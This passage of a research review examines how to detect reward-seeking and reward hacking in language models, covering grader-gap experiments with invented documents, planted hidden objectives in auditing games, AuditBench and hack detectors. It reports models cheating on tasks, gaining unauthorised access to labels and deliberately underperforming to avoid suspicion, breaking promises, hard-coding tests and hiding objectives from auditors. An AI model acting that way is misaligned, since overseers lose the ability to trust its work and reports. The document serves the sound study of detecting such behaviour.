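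A removal test alone would have suggested that those prompts did not contribute to the traits. One plausible explanation is that the rest of the data also taught the model the traits, while the new teacher's answers gave it examples of different behaviour. Engels and Nanda still do not know which examples or features of the data were responsible. Their experiments did not involve rewards, but the same reasoning probably applies to them. If a behaviour persists after one reward is removed, that reward may still have been making it more common. Replacing the reward with one that favours a different behaviour would be an informative second test.

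### Differences between identical runs

Two training runs with the same recipe can produce models that behave differently, because chance affects which rollouts the policy samples and the order in which it trains on them. A difference between one run with a reward and one run without it could therefore be due to chance alone.

*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) studies the same problem on a smaller scale by examining how leaving out a single training example changes a model. Because training on the same data can produce many different networks, it treats the result of training as a distribution and uses a t-test to check whether the example's effect can be distinguished from training noise.

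The same test gives the number of runs a retraining experiment would need. Suppose the share of answers showing a habit varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If three runs use the reward and three don't, their averages must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With ten runs of each kind, a difference of about 5 points is enough, but testing one component then takes 20 training runs.

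Sampling more answers does not solve this problem. Ten thousand answers from one model show very precisely how often that model produces the behaviour, but not how another training run would have turned out.

Developers can save money by starting both versions from the same saved copy, partway through a run, and training each for a short time. Chance differences then have less time to build up. But the experiment measures only the pressure at that point, so it would miss a reward that established the habit early on. Smaller models are cheaper too, but the motorway experiment by Pan and colleagues showed that an exploit may appear only in models above a certain size.

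### Why a general motive can win

Some behaviours may grow because of the range of tasks, with no single reward to blame. *Physics of RL* explores this with its toy model, in which a fraction $p$ of rollouts reason about reward and earn $s$ on average, while the rest rely on ordinary skill and earn $l$. It expresses each of these numbers as a logistic curve of an underlying quantity that training adjusts. If training follows the slope of the expected reward, the log-odds of $p$ and $l$ change at the rates

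$$p(1-p)(s-l) \quad \text{and} \quad (1-p)\,l(1-l)$$

Suppose reward-seeking starts in 1 per cent of rollouts and earns 0.6, while ordinary skill earns 0.2. Despite reward-seeking's large advantage, the first rate is only 0.004, while the second is 0.16. Ordinary skill improves forty times as fast because the model practises it in 99 rollouts out of 100. If $s$ stays at 0.6, reward-seeking will have reached only 1.02 per cent of rollouts when ordinary skill catches up.

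Suppose the model trains on many such tasks, and a tendency to reason about reward carries over fully from each task to all the others, while ordinary skill does not carry over at all. The rate at which the model learns to reason about reward is then multiplied by the number of tasks. With about 55 tasks, reward-seeking reaches half of all rollouts before ordinary skill catches up. With 100 tasks, it passes half while ordinary skill still earns only about 0.3, and the model then practises the ordinary approach less and less.

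If reward-seeking starts in 1 rollout in 1,000, it takes about 540 tasks to reach half of rollouts, and a motive that is ten times rarer needs almost ten times as many tasks. The essay's simulations show a similar pattern, with the number of tasks needed forming a nearly straight line when plotted against the starting rate on logarithmic scales. Other simulations used tasks that differ from one another, with more transfer between similar tasks. More tasks still favoured reward-seeking, provided that it helped on average and transferred at least as well as ordinary skill.

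Much of the argument depends on that proviso. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers between tasks, and reward-seeking may have little advantage in a model that gets generally better at mathematics or programming. Another commenter asked about reward-seeking that only uses the ordinary skill for each task. In the formula this would make $s$ equal to $l$, and reward-seeking would neither grow nor shrink. But if reward-seeking benefits from ordinary skill and also keeps some advantage of its own, the essay notes, it wins more easily than in the basic model.

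Nobody has measured these quantities in a large training run. The essay describes testing the model on existing runs as hopeless, because researchers can't study any one assumption carefully there. It proposes building small language models in which researchers can measure, and perhaps set, the advantage of each motive and how well it transfers. Until someone does this, the model gives a reason to expect varied training to produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't predict how much.

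The first rate also depends on $p$ itself, so when $p$ is small, a motive that starts twice as common grows about twice as fast. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes such "rich-get-richer" dynamics and looks at the tendencies a model already has when heavy reinforcement learning begins. If a behaviour comes from the starting model, two runs of the retraining test that share that model may both develop it, whichever reward the developers remove.

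Under the same framework, a high reward makes the model better at a behaviour and strengthens the motive behind it, at the expense of other motives. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, therefore suggests that anyone changing a reward should ask which of the two the change will affect, and warns that interventions aimed at motives are not very predictable at present.

### Asking the model to point out exploits

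All of these methods start from a behaviour that somebody has already noticed. Caleb Biddulph, who worked on the problem at the research training programme MATS, proposed a way to find exploits before the real training run. Developers first do a trial run in which they prompt the model to look for unintended exploits in the task. Whenever it finds one, they want it to write "CHEAT:" followed by an explanation, and then use the exploit.

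In a trial run, reinforcement learning still makes successful exploits more common, but the model labels them. The developers search the rollouts for the label, check which exploits are real, and fix the environment. They can repeat this until they find nothing new, then start the real run with an ordinary prompt. Developers can find more exploits this way than by prompting alone, because the policy gets many attempts and a reward for each success.

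Biddulph reports that this method worked in the one environment where it was tried, but says it is barely tested. The idea is promising, but there is no count of the exploits it found or missed.

The method relies on the model recognising an exploit as an exploit. A model is likely to do so for some of the most worrying exploits, such as o3's cheating on the graphics-chip task, which o3 told METR was not what the user intended. It is much less likely to do so for habits of style. A model that has learned to mention goblins has no reason to write "CHEAT:" first, since a playful metaphor breaks no rule.

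Flattery is an intermediate case. A commenter asked whether a chatbot trained on human ratings would announce that it was about to flatter someone, or would just become more flattering. Biddulph expected the method to work less well there. A chatbot that reasons about how to please each user could report what it is doing, but one that flatters by habit might have nothing to report, just as people would struggle to announce every hand gesture, and it might well get equally high ratings. If the model already flattered users before the trial, and flattery is rewarded, it may never do anything it would recognise as a new trick.

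One remedy Biddulph suggested is a prompt that asks the model to think of several strategies, predict how each would earn reward, and rate how unintended its choice is from 1 to 10. The rating avoids the need for a sharp line between cheating and honest work. Another is to add a bonus to the reward for reporting real exploits and a small penalty for false alarms. This works for a changed unit test, which a person can verify. It is harder for flattery, because the people who check the report may like the flattery too. Even if the report is correct, that reward is hard to fix because the raters' taste would stay the same.

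The reward can also lead the model to stop labelling its cheating. A program that passes by cheating gets the same score with or without a label, so training doesn't preserve the habit of labelling unless the developers reward it. If the grader reads the whole answer, an admission of cheating may lower the score, and training will then favour exploits that the model doesn't mention. Developers can avoid this penalty by removing the labels before grading.

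Developers can also look for habits the labels missed by comparing the model's answers from before and after the trial run. If a habit became more common but was never labelled, the model either didn't recognise it as an exploit or didn't report it. The trial prompt may have encouraged some of these habits, so developers would need a run with the ordinary prompt to see which ones the reward favours without it.

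## Testing whether a model acts on beliefs about its grader

Developers may know which reward made a behaviour common without knowing why the trained model does it. A model whose goal is a high score may write the same proper code as one whose goal is to do what its developers intend. If both behave identically on every training task, each answer is equally likely under either goal, so by Bayes' rule, no number of good answers on those tasks changes the odds between the two goals.

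More varied training often corrects a wrong lesson, but it may not correct reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them. X-rays from more hospitals would expose that error. A reward-seeking model, however, adjusts to whatever the grader wants, so it also scores well on the new examples and its reward-seeking isn't penalised.

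### What models write about graders

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in it they sometimes openly consider how the answer will be judged. Højmark and colleagues describe a test in which a user asked a copy of OpenAI's o3, saved late in training, for a random odd number. Stray metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. They also cite a case in which Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

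These examples show that models sometimes reason this way, but not how often. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. If the language model that labelled the transcripts was right, at least 7 per cent of transcripts contained such actions without explicit reasoning about the grader. The reasoning can also be hard to connect to the action, because it often includes several guesses about the test's purpose. Højmark and colleagues could rarely tell which guess had determined the outcome.

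The trend also depended on how the transcripts were read. On these tests, the later checkpoint searched for grading files more often than the earlier one, but references to pleasing a grader were about equally common in both.

### Telling the model what the grader wants

A better test is to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes. The easiest way is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. In short programming tasks, Højmark and colleagues added a note saying that the grader preferred one coding style and another party preferred the opposite, then swapped the two preferences. When they also ordered the model to please one party above all others, the method correctly identified that party.

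Without such an order, the results were unstable. GPT-5.5 favoured the grader over two rival parties by 19 and 40 percentage points. When the researchers added one line naming the task "subtle_bug", which tends to make models reason about a test's purpose, these figures fell to −9 and −5. In one transcript, GPT-5.5's reasoning raised the possibility that the conflict was a "trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI".

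Højmark and colleagues conclude that prompts can detect reward-seeking but can't rank models by it. One of their reasons is weak because it assumes something they wanted to test. They expected reward-seeking to increase during o3's training, and they distrust the prompts partly because the results didn't show that increase. A better reason is that adding one line to the prompt can change the measure's sign, so it can't rank models reliably.

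### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Synthetic document finetuning changes a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents that treat a claim as true. The claim can then be left out of the prompt, where it might make the model suspicious. Højmark and colleagues first described a world in which, for example, OpenAI's code grader prefers Python lists built with list comprehensions, a compact syntax, to those built with for-loops. A language model drew facts from this description and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. The tested model was then trained to predict the documents' text, as in pretraining. The documents describe what graders reward but never how AI models respond, because the tested model might copy a described response.

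Teaching a model a single new belief about its grader would not be enough to show that it is trying to please the grader. If the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing them, it may have inferred that users want them too. In early experiments, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents claiming that EU law required comprehensions, and began to write them because it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law. Behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents named, so the experiments could not show whom the model was trying to please.

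Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences, and finetuned two copies of the model. In the first copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and the other authority $D$ prefers its opposite. The second copy's documents reverse the two. If $R$ is the share of a copy's answers that have the feature, then

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

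If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 per cent of its answers and the second in 40 per cent, the grader gap is 30 percentage points.

A simple model helps to show what this measures. Let $b$ be the model's ordinary log-odds of using the feature. Suppose the documents about the grader move the log-odds by $g$ towards the grader's preference, and those about the other authority move them by $d$ towards that authority's preference. The two copies then have log-odds of $b + g - d$ and $b - g + d$, and the gap in log-odds is

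$$2(g - d)$$

The ordinary tendency $b$ cancels, so a model that already tended to use comprehensions won't look like a reward-seeker. A model that gives the grader and the user equal weight has a gap of zero. But $g$ could also be large because the documents about the grader are easier to believe or remember. To reduce this risk, Højmark and colleagues matched the two sets of documents in length, number and tone.

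### The gap during o3's training

They applied the method to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They used three style choices that don't affect whether code is correct: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or letting the program stop. The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law was a control, since a model writing code has little reason to consider it. Testing every combination of authority pair, style choice and direction took 36 finetuned models per checkpoint.

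Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap between the grader and each of its three rivals grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps between pairs of rivals stayed comparatively flat and close to zero. In the forum post *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues take this as a sign that the change was specific to the grader, arguing that every gap would have risen if the model had just become more likely to follow any authority in its documents.

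Under the simple model, however, the controls show that the grader carries special weight, but not that training increased its weight relative to the others. Suppose that at the early checkpoint, documents about the grader move the log-odds by 0.5, and those about users and leadership by 0.1 each. The gap between the grader and users is 0.8, and the gap between users and leadership is zero. If a later checkpoint responds three times as strongly to all the documents, the first gap grows to 2.4 and the second stays at zero, even though the grader's relative weight hasn't changed.

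There is some evidence that later checkpoints made more use of the documents. On ten of the tests, the share of transcripts with the longest reasoning that mentioned a preference from the documents rose from about 1 per cent at the early checkpoint to 11 per cent at the late one. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only transcripts in which the model recalled a preference correctly, and the average grader gap still grew. But this filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten tests, so the result is weak evidence against the alternative.

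Højmark and colleagues put the probability that the average grader gap grew at more than 99.9 per cent for each rival. Results varied more on individual tests. On one that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the probability that the gap between the grader and users grew was only 17 per cent. These probabilities account for chance differences between sampled answers, but not between training runs. The researchers finetuned each copy once. When they repeated one finetuning five times on a smaller model, the results stayed within 4 to 6 points of each other, although any two runs shared more than 80 per cent of their documents. They also studied only one o3 run, so nobody knows how much the trend would vary if OpenAI trained o3 again.

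### Breaking a promise

A preference for double quotation marks is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one task, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work, but to get access it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of the model learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The table shows the share of attempts in which each copy broke its promise.

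| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so chance variation in the answers can't explain the difference between the checkpoints. The pattern was similar on a second test, in which the model suffers bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

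The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed little, even though the same documents said that the leadership strictly demanded honesty. Learning that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the promise-breaking. One would expect both results from a reward-seeker that already assumed graders reward finished work. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general.

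The model's honesty depended heavily on what it had read about the grader, and an ordinary honesty test would not have revealed this. A developer who saw only the late copy with the 9 per cent rate would probably think it fairly trustworthy.

### Models with known motives

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They gave the model tasks in which these parties wanted different things and told it to side with one of them. They kept the attempts in which it did, removed the instruction from its reasoning, and finetuned the model on those attempts.

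On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a grader gap of 81 points against users on comprehensions. But on three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the training, because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new preference least reliably. The training still shifted the gap towards users on all four tests, so a change in the gap seems more informative than its sign.

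They also tested two models that had learned to edit the test files when Redwood Research trained them by reinforcement learning to pass unit tests. On comprehensions, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for its reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had separately judged that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more strongly, which fits these results. Kimi K2.5 may also have responded less because it comes from another developer, and the documents described OpenAI's graders and leadership.

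The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the hacking models seem to have learned something broader than one trick. This is encouraging, but to treat the result as confirmation that the method detects reward-seeking, we have to assume that training on hacks makes models seek reward. Højmark and colleagues also draw that conclusion from the same result. The three models trained to please a known party are a cleaner check, though their preferences came from a small amount of finetuning and may be shallower than those from a long training run.

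### Does the finetuning change only the belief?

The method assumes that the documents change what a model believes about the grader without changing its motives, but the evidence suggests that they change its motives somewhat too. Before finetuning on the documents, the three versions of gpt-oss-120b sided with the party they had learned to please in 67 to 72 per cent of new conflicts. Afterwards, they did so in only 37 to 46 per cent. They still chose that party about three times as often as either of the others, so the finetuning weakened the motive it was supposed to measure but did not remove it.

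Both copies go through the same kind of finetuning, so such damage probably shrinks the gap more often than it creates one. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the original and finetuned models on a broad range of unrelated prompts, which would have shown what else had changed.

Beliefs and motives are also hard to separate when a model recalls what it has read. The version trained to please OpenAI's leadership almost always stated the leadership's preference correctly, but did so for EU law only 27 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained it on the EU documents alone, it answered correctly every time. In a closer look at the conflicting case, 18 per cent of its answers about EU law recalled both preferences and then gave the leadership's. A model may therefore think about its grader more often because it cares more about it, in which case better recall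 is part of reward-seeking and not a rival explanation.

But long training on graded programming tasks could also make a model recall facts about graders more easily without giving it the goal of satisfying them. Højmark and colleagues suggest, but have not run, a test in which the grader's preferences conflict with Python's official style guide. The guide is at least as closely associated with programming as graders are, so if the model still followed the grader, association would be a less likely explanation.

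### From invented graders to real ones

The documents can show how a model treats its grader only if the model believes they describe that grader. Some transcripts suggest that it does. For example, one finetuned o3 checkpoint recalled the documents' claims as details of its own training and chose its quotation marks based on them. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 answers for signs that a model suspected the information was planted. They found one possible case, in a reward-hacking model, but the search could not detect suspicions that a model did not write down.

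In a reply on the forum post, one of the researchers predicted that fake documents might stop working on models that are better at self-reflection or have a more coherent picture of the world. Developers could also train models to notice false facts. A model that recognised the documents as false might hide its preferences, as GPT-5.5 sometimes did when it read about the grader in a prompt.

Even with current models, a small gap is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. Models that could recite the new beliefs when asked often failed to use them in more complex tasks. If a new model shows no gap, it may not seek reward, or it may not have recalled the planted belief during the task. Most of the tests were also short programming tasks, which are very different from the work of an agent left unsupervised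 for days.

### Motives that nobody varied

The grader gap compares only the authorities that someone has chosen to write documents about, so Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some other authority influences the model more than the grader does. Their example is OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave.

The gap also doesn't distinguish between different reasons for pleasing a grader. A model may value approval for its own sake or seek it to avoid being modified. Redwood Research adds a third case, a model that cares only about the reward that follows its current action. Language models usually receive one reward at the end of a task, so the reward that follows each action is the reward for the whole task, and this model would show the same grader gap as an ordinary reward-seeker. Redwood thinks it might be less likely to take over, though,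 because it could achieve little with a single action.

Developers could try to separate such motives with new documents. For example, the documents could tell one copy of the model that the company deploys high-scoring models and tell the other that it retires them. A model that seeks reward for its own sake should behave the same in both cases, while one that seeks deployment should behave differently. In the forum comments, one of the researchers suggests using the method to study sycophancy or secret loyalties. In each of these experiments, somebody has to think of a motive before the method can test for it.

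### Grader awareness in Anthropic's models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, with "only modest behavioral effects", and that its written reasoning reflects its later behaviour well. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, replies that monitoring written reasoning misses any reasoning the model does not write down. Some of Anthropic's own evidence supports this concern. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompts nor the model's written output mentioned grading.

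Anthropic (2026), in passages quoted by a commenter on the forum post, also studied Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model. Researchers used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text, and checked its findings with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on that activity. In some coding environments, especially those where the grader was easy to exploit, the model was often aware of the grader without writing this down. Digital Applied (2026) reports such awareness in about 24 per cent of training episodes in these environments, including 6 per cent in which the model was actively exploiting the grader. The awareness mostly seemed to be a passive belief that someone would grade the work.

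To test whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers used a technique called steering to push the model's internal activity away from it while the model worked. Three habits that they thought graders encouraged became less common, and the model earned less reward. The change in habits is stronger evidence than the drop in reward, because steering could also lower reward by making the model work worse in general. Anthropic describes the effects as "primarily superficial" because they mainly concerned style and presentation, and it found no severe increase in misaligned behaviour.

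Something other than grader awareness must help explain why the model's habits differ between deployment and the relevant training environments. Awareness was weaker in deployment, but when the researchers made training environments look more like deployment, some of the same habits changed considerably while awareness fell only modestly, if at all.

Anthropic's mild results are compatible with the large gap in o3, because steering makes a model think less about its grader, whereas the invented documents change what it thinks the grader wants. A model that stops thinking about its grader may keep the habits it learned in training, but the same model might behave very differently if it believed the grader now rewarded something else. The models also differ, and the o3 checkpoints had no safety training. Using both methods on one model would show how much of the difference in results comes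 from the methods.

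## How well audits and detectors find what they were not told to look for

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has objectives or habits that its developers did not intend. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes one that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4 before its release, which included checks for sycophancy and hidden goals. Such audits are hard to assess because, when the auditors report nothing, nobody can tell whether the model is fine or the auditors missed something. Researchers therefore plant an objective in a model, keep it secret from the auditors, and compare the auditors' reports with what they planted.

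Planting an objective takes more care than planting a behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues point out that researchers can train a model to behave in a particular way but can't directly control which objective it learns. They compare the problem to a corporate spy who does the job well while secretly working towards something else. They chose to plant a form of reward-seeking, in which the model does whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when it knows users would not want it.

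### Teaching a model to please reward models

Marks and colleagues made up 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. For example, reward models were said to give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate where it doesn't belong and to Python code whose variable names break the language's conventions, and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. The researchers then used synthetic document finetuning to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku these claims, training it on invented articles, memos and paper abstracts that credited the discovery to a fictional Oxford study. At this stage, the model had learned about the biases but exploited them no more than before.

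Next, the researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 biases, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that had those 47 biases. They removed demonstrations in which any of the other five could have applied, and the simulated reward model did not include those five. The trained model began to exploit them anyway. One of the five was a supposed bias toward poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and the model started writing such verses although it had never been rewarded for one. When the researchers repeated the training without the invented documents, this generalisation was much weaker, so it depended partly on the information about reward models in those documents.

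A second test used biases that the model had never encountered. The researchers showed it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models like blocks of code, and asked about a different article. The trained model sometimes put a pointless code block in its answer. To check whether it had just become more suggestible, they also tried articles about the tastes of four other groups, including mathematicians and academic reviewers. They then subtracted the rate at which the model catered to those groups from the rate at which it catered to reward models. The difference, which resembles the grader gap, was close to zero at first and rose as the model learned to exploit the original biases.

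The model was trained not to admit its objective when asked, because a confession would have made the game too easy. One of the 52 biases was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit the influence of reward-model errors, and the model's reinforcement learning included prompts that tried to make it confess.

### Four teams and one model

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's verses about poems to its exploitation of reward-model biases, and list more than 90 per cent of the biases. The times below show how long a team took to discover that the model knew about the biases.

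| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and training data | A sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model and training data | Prefilled answers and a sparse autoencoder | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers and keyword searches | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Not discovered | Over 14 | Over 70 |

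A single researcher on Team 1 made the discovery by giving the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and checking which entries in the sparse autoencoder's dictionary became active. After going through almost 200 entries, the researcher found one that was most active on training documents about reward-model biases, and reading those documents largely solved the game.

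Team 3 used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The team wrote openings that imitated a private notepad where the model reminded itself what not to mention. Several of the hundreds of continuations mentioned reward models or an Oxford study, and the team planned to search the training data for those terms. It found a relevant document slightly sooner, by luck, when it searched for Carlos Mendoza, a fictional person in one of the reinforcement learning samples. The document was invented and also had a character with that name, because the language models involved kept choosing the same names.

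Team 4 identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours and never found the cause. It noticed many odd behaviours but couldn't rule out that somebody had directly trained the model to show each one. With the training data, it could have ruled this out for many of them.

### What the documents gave away

All three successful teams identified the biases by finding the invented documents. These made up only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining text the teams received, or about 450 of 4.5 million sequences, but they described the biases plainly. Each of those sequences also contained several of the documents side by side, so a team that found one could easily find others.

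Marks and colleagues later tried a much simpler method, semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. With Team 1's sentence as the query, one of the invented documents ranked 20th. The search used a small open model and did not involve the model under investigation, so Team 1's success doesn't show that the sparse autoencoder revealed something hidden inside that model. Better evidence comes from follow-up tests in which the researchers searched with examples of the behaviour, such as a recipe with misplaced chocolate. The sparse autoencoder still picked out the reward-model entries, but the semantic search usually failed.

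The documents also made the model more likely to reveal clues to its hidden objective. Given an empty prompt, it wrote about reward-model biases in 12 of 500 samples. With Team 3's prefilled notepad, 11 per cent of its continuations mentioned reward models or training from human feedback, even though the researchers had trained it to resist this kind of trick. A real developer's training data would rarely explain the model's hidden objective, and nobody wrote such documents for GPT-5.1, whose reward favoured goblins.

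In principle, auditors could win the game without the training data, because the model would list all 52 biases if asked directly about the Oxford study. But they would first have to know about the study. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a rerun of the game with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, auditing agents with this tool and no training data identified the cause in 12 per cent of runs, while agents that could only chat or use sparse autoencoders almost never did. That is a real improvement on Team 4, but the agents still failed in 88 per cent of runs, even though the model had been trained on text that described its objective.

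### Fifty-six models to audit

A single model can't show which auditing methods work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They chose 14 behaviours, taught each in two ways, and trained the resulting models not to confess, also in two ways. Some behaviours, such as flattery, are visible in most conversations, while others appear only in certain circumstances. Some versions give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. Others, when given impossible programming problems, hard-code answers to the tests and present the result as a complete solution.

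The researchers taught the behaviours either with chat transcripts that demonstrated them or with 40,000 invented documents that described them. To stop the models from confessing, they trained some to imitate evasive answers. They trained the rest with a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of them was correct.

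| What the auditor had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A second model that wrote many prefilled openings | 51.6% |
| A second model that set up conversations for the model to continue as the user | 53.2% |
| A second model that wrote plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

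The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. They all work by getting the model to write something other than an ordinary reply, since its training against confession mainly covered ordinary replies. But much of their advantage came from models taught with documents, which the tools in effect prompt to repeat their training text.

The way a model was trained affected auditors' success more than most of the tools did. Averaged over the tools, auditors succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models taught with documents and given the weaker training against confession, but in 22.2 per cent on models taught with transcripts and given the stronger training. On this harder group, nine of the twelve additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

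Agents with good evidence did not always guess well. On one model that hard-coded tests, a sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of programming-contest problems, which is very close to the answer. But the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never set a task that would have exposed the hard-coding. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents spent their time on those. The agent never used the plain-text tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a second model to operate it. Haiku 4.5 is well behind today's best models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to close some of the gap between evidence and guesses.

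Repeating the audit helps less than it would if the runs were independent, because successes are concentrated in certain behaviours. Ten independent runs, each with a 22.2 per cent chance of success, would include at least one success 92 per cent of the time. With chat alone, however, agents recognised an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs and deference to mistaken users in only 17. Ten runs also produce a hundred guesses. In the benchmark, these can be checked against a known answer, but a developer would have to investigate them all.

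Two newer methods try to make the model itself reveal the behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, finetuned many copies of one model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained a single small add-on that makes all the copies describe what they have learned. It also works on copies finetuned in very different ways, and it achieved the best results at the time on an existing auditing benchmark. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) finetunes the suspect model on a small, fixed set of examples, which can bring out a hidden behaviour even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. This second method has so far worked in controlled settings, and nobody has compared it with other auditing methods.

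### Auditors that hacked their own reward

Auditing agents miss so much that an obvious step is to train them. Rosu and Wang (2026) did this with Haiku 4.5 in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, and their first two rewards both failed in familiar ways.

The first reward scored how concerning the auditor's findings were, and the targets were ordinary released models. The second was pass-or-fail, and the targets had a behaviour planted in their system prompts. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. The first reward is misspecified because it favours alarming findings whether or not they are justified. An auditor that correctly reports that a model is harmless gets a low score, just as the models trained by Shi and colleagues got no reward for answering "I don't know".

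Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario, and rewarded the better one. They also devoted half of each training batch to calibration on targets with nothing planted, which was necessary to keep false alarms rare. After three passes through the training data, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, about level with Opus 4.6 at 13.1. These realism scores are low, and a model that can tell it is being audited may behave better than usual.

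The transcripts suggest that the auditor learned something useful. The best version came to rely on controlled experiments, changing how it framed a scenario and comparing the target's responses. The version trained on alarming findings pressed its targets to confess, which works poorly on models that admit to faults they don't have. Because the successful reward was still a judge's preference, some of the improvement might come from learning what the judge likes. The trained auditor's better results on AuditBench's models are stronger evidence, because the researchers know the right answer for those models and the behaviour is in the model's parameters, not its prompt.

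### Catching one hack at a time

A detector has a narrower job than an auditor because it only has to decide whether a particular answer is a hack. It is usually a language model that reads the transcript. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 in this role on its 3,632 successful hacks and 2,352 legitimate runs. The common measure of a detector is its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen hack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen legitimate run. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

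GPT-5.4 scored 0.97 when it could read the policy's reasoning and 0.92 when it saw only the actions and their results. With the threshold set so that 5 per cent of legitimate runs raise a false alarm, it caught 82 per cent of hacks with the reasoning and 44 per cent without it. Suppose 1 in 100 runs is a hack. Out of 10,000 runs, the detector that reads the reasoning would flag 82 hacks and 495 legitimate runs, so about one flag in seven would be correct. Without the reasoning, about one in twelve would be correct.

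Written reasoning can also mislead. A model may take a shortcut and then write a respectable derivation that ends at the answer it already had. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, propose a test for this, based on the idea that a hack is usually easier than the task. They cut the model's reasoning off at several points, force it to answer immediately, and measure the average reward $r$ of those early answers. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

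$$\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\left[\,r \mid \text{first fraction } t \text{ of the reasoning}\,\right] dt$$

A response scores about 0.2 if the model can't answer until the last fifth of its reasoning, and close to 1 if the model took the answer from a leak in the prompt, because it could have answered at once, however long a derivation it wrote. A response counts as a hack if it scores above the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

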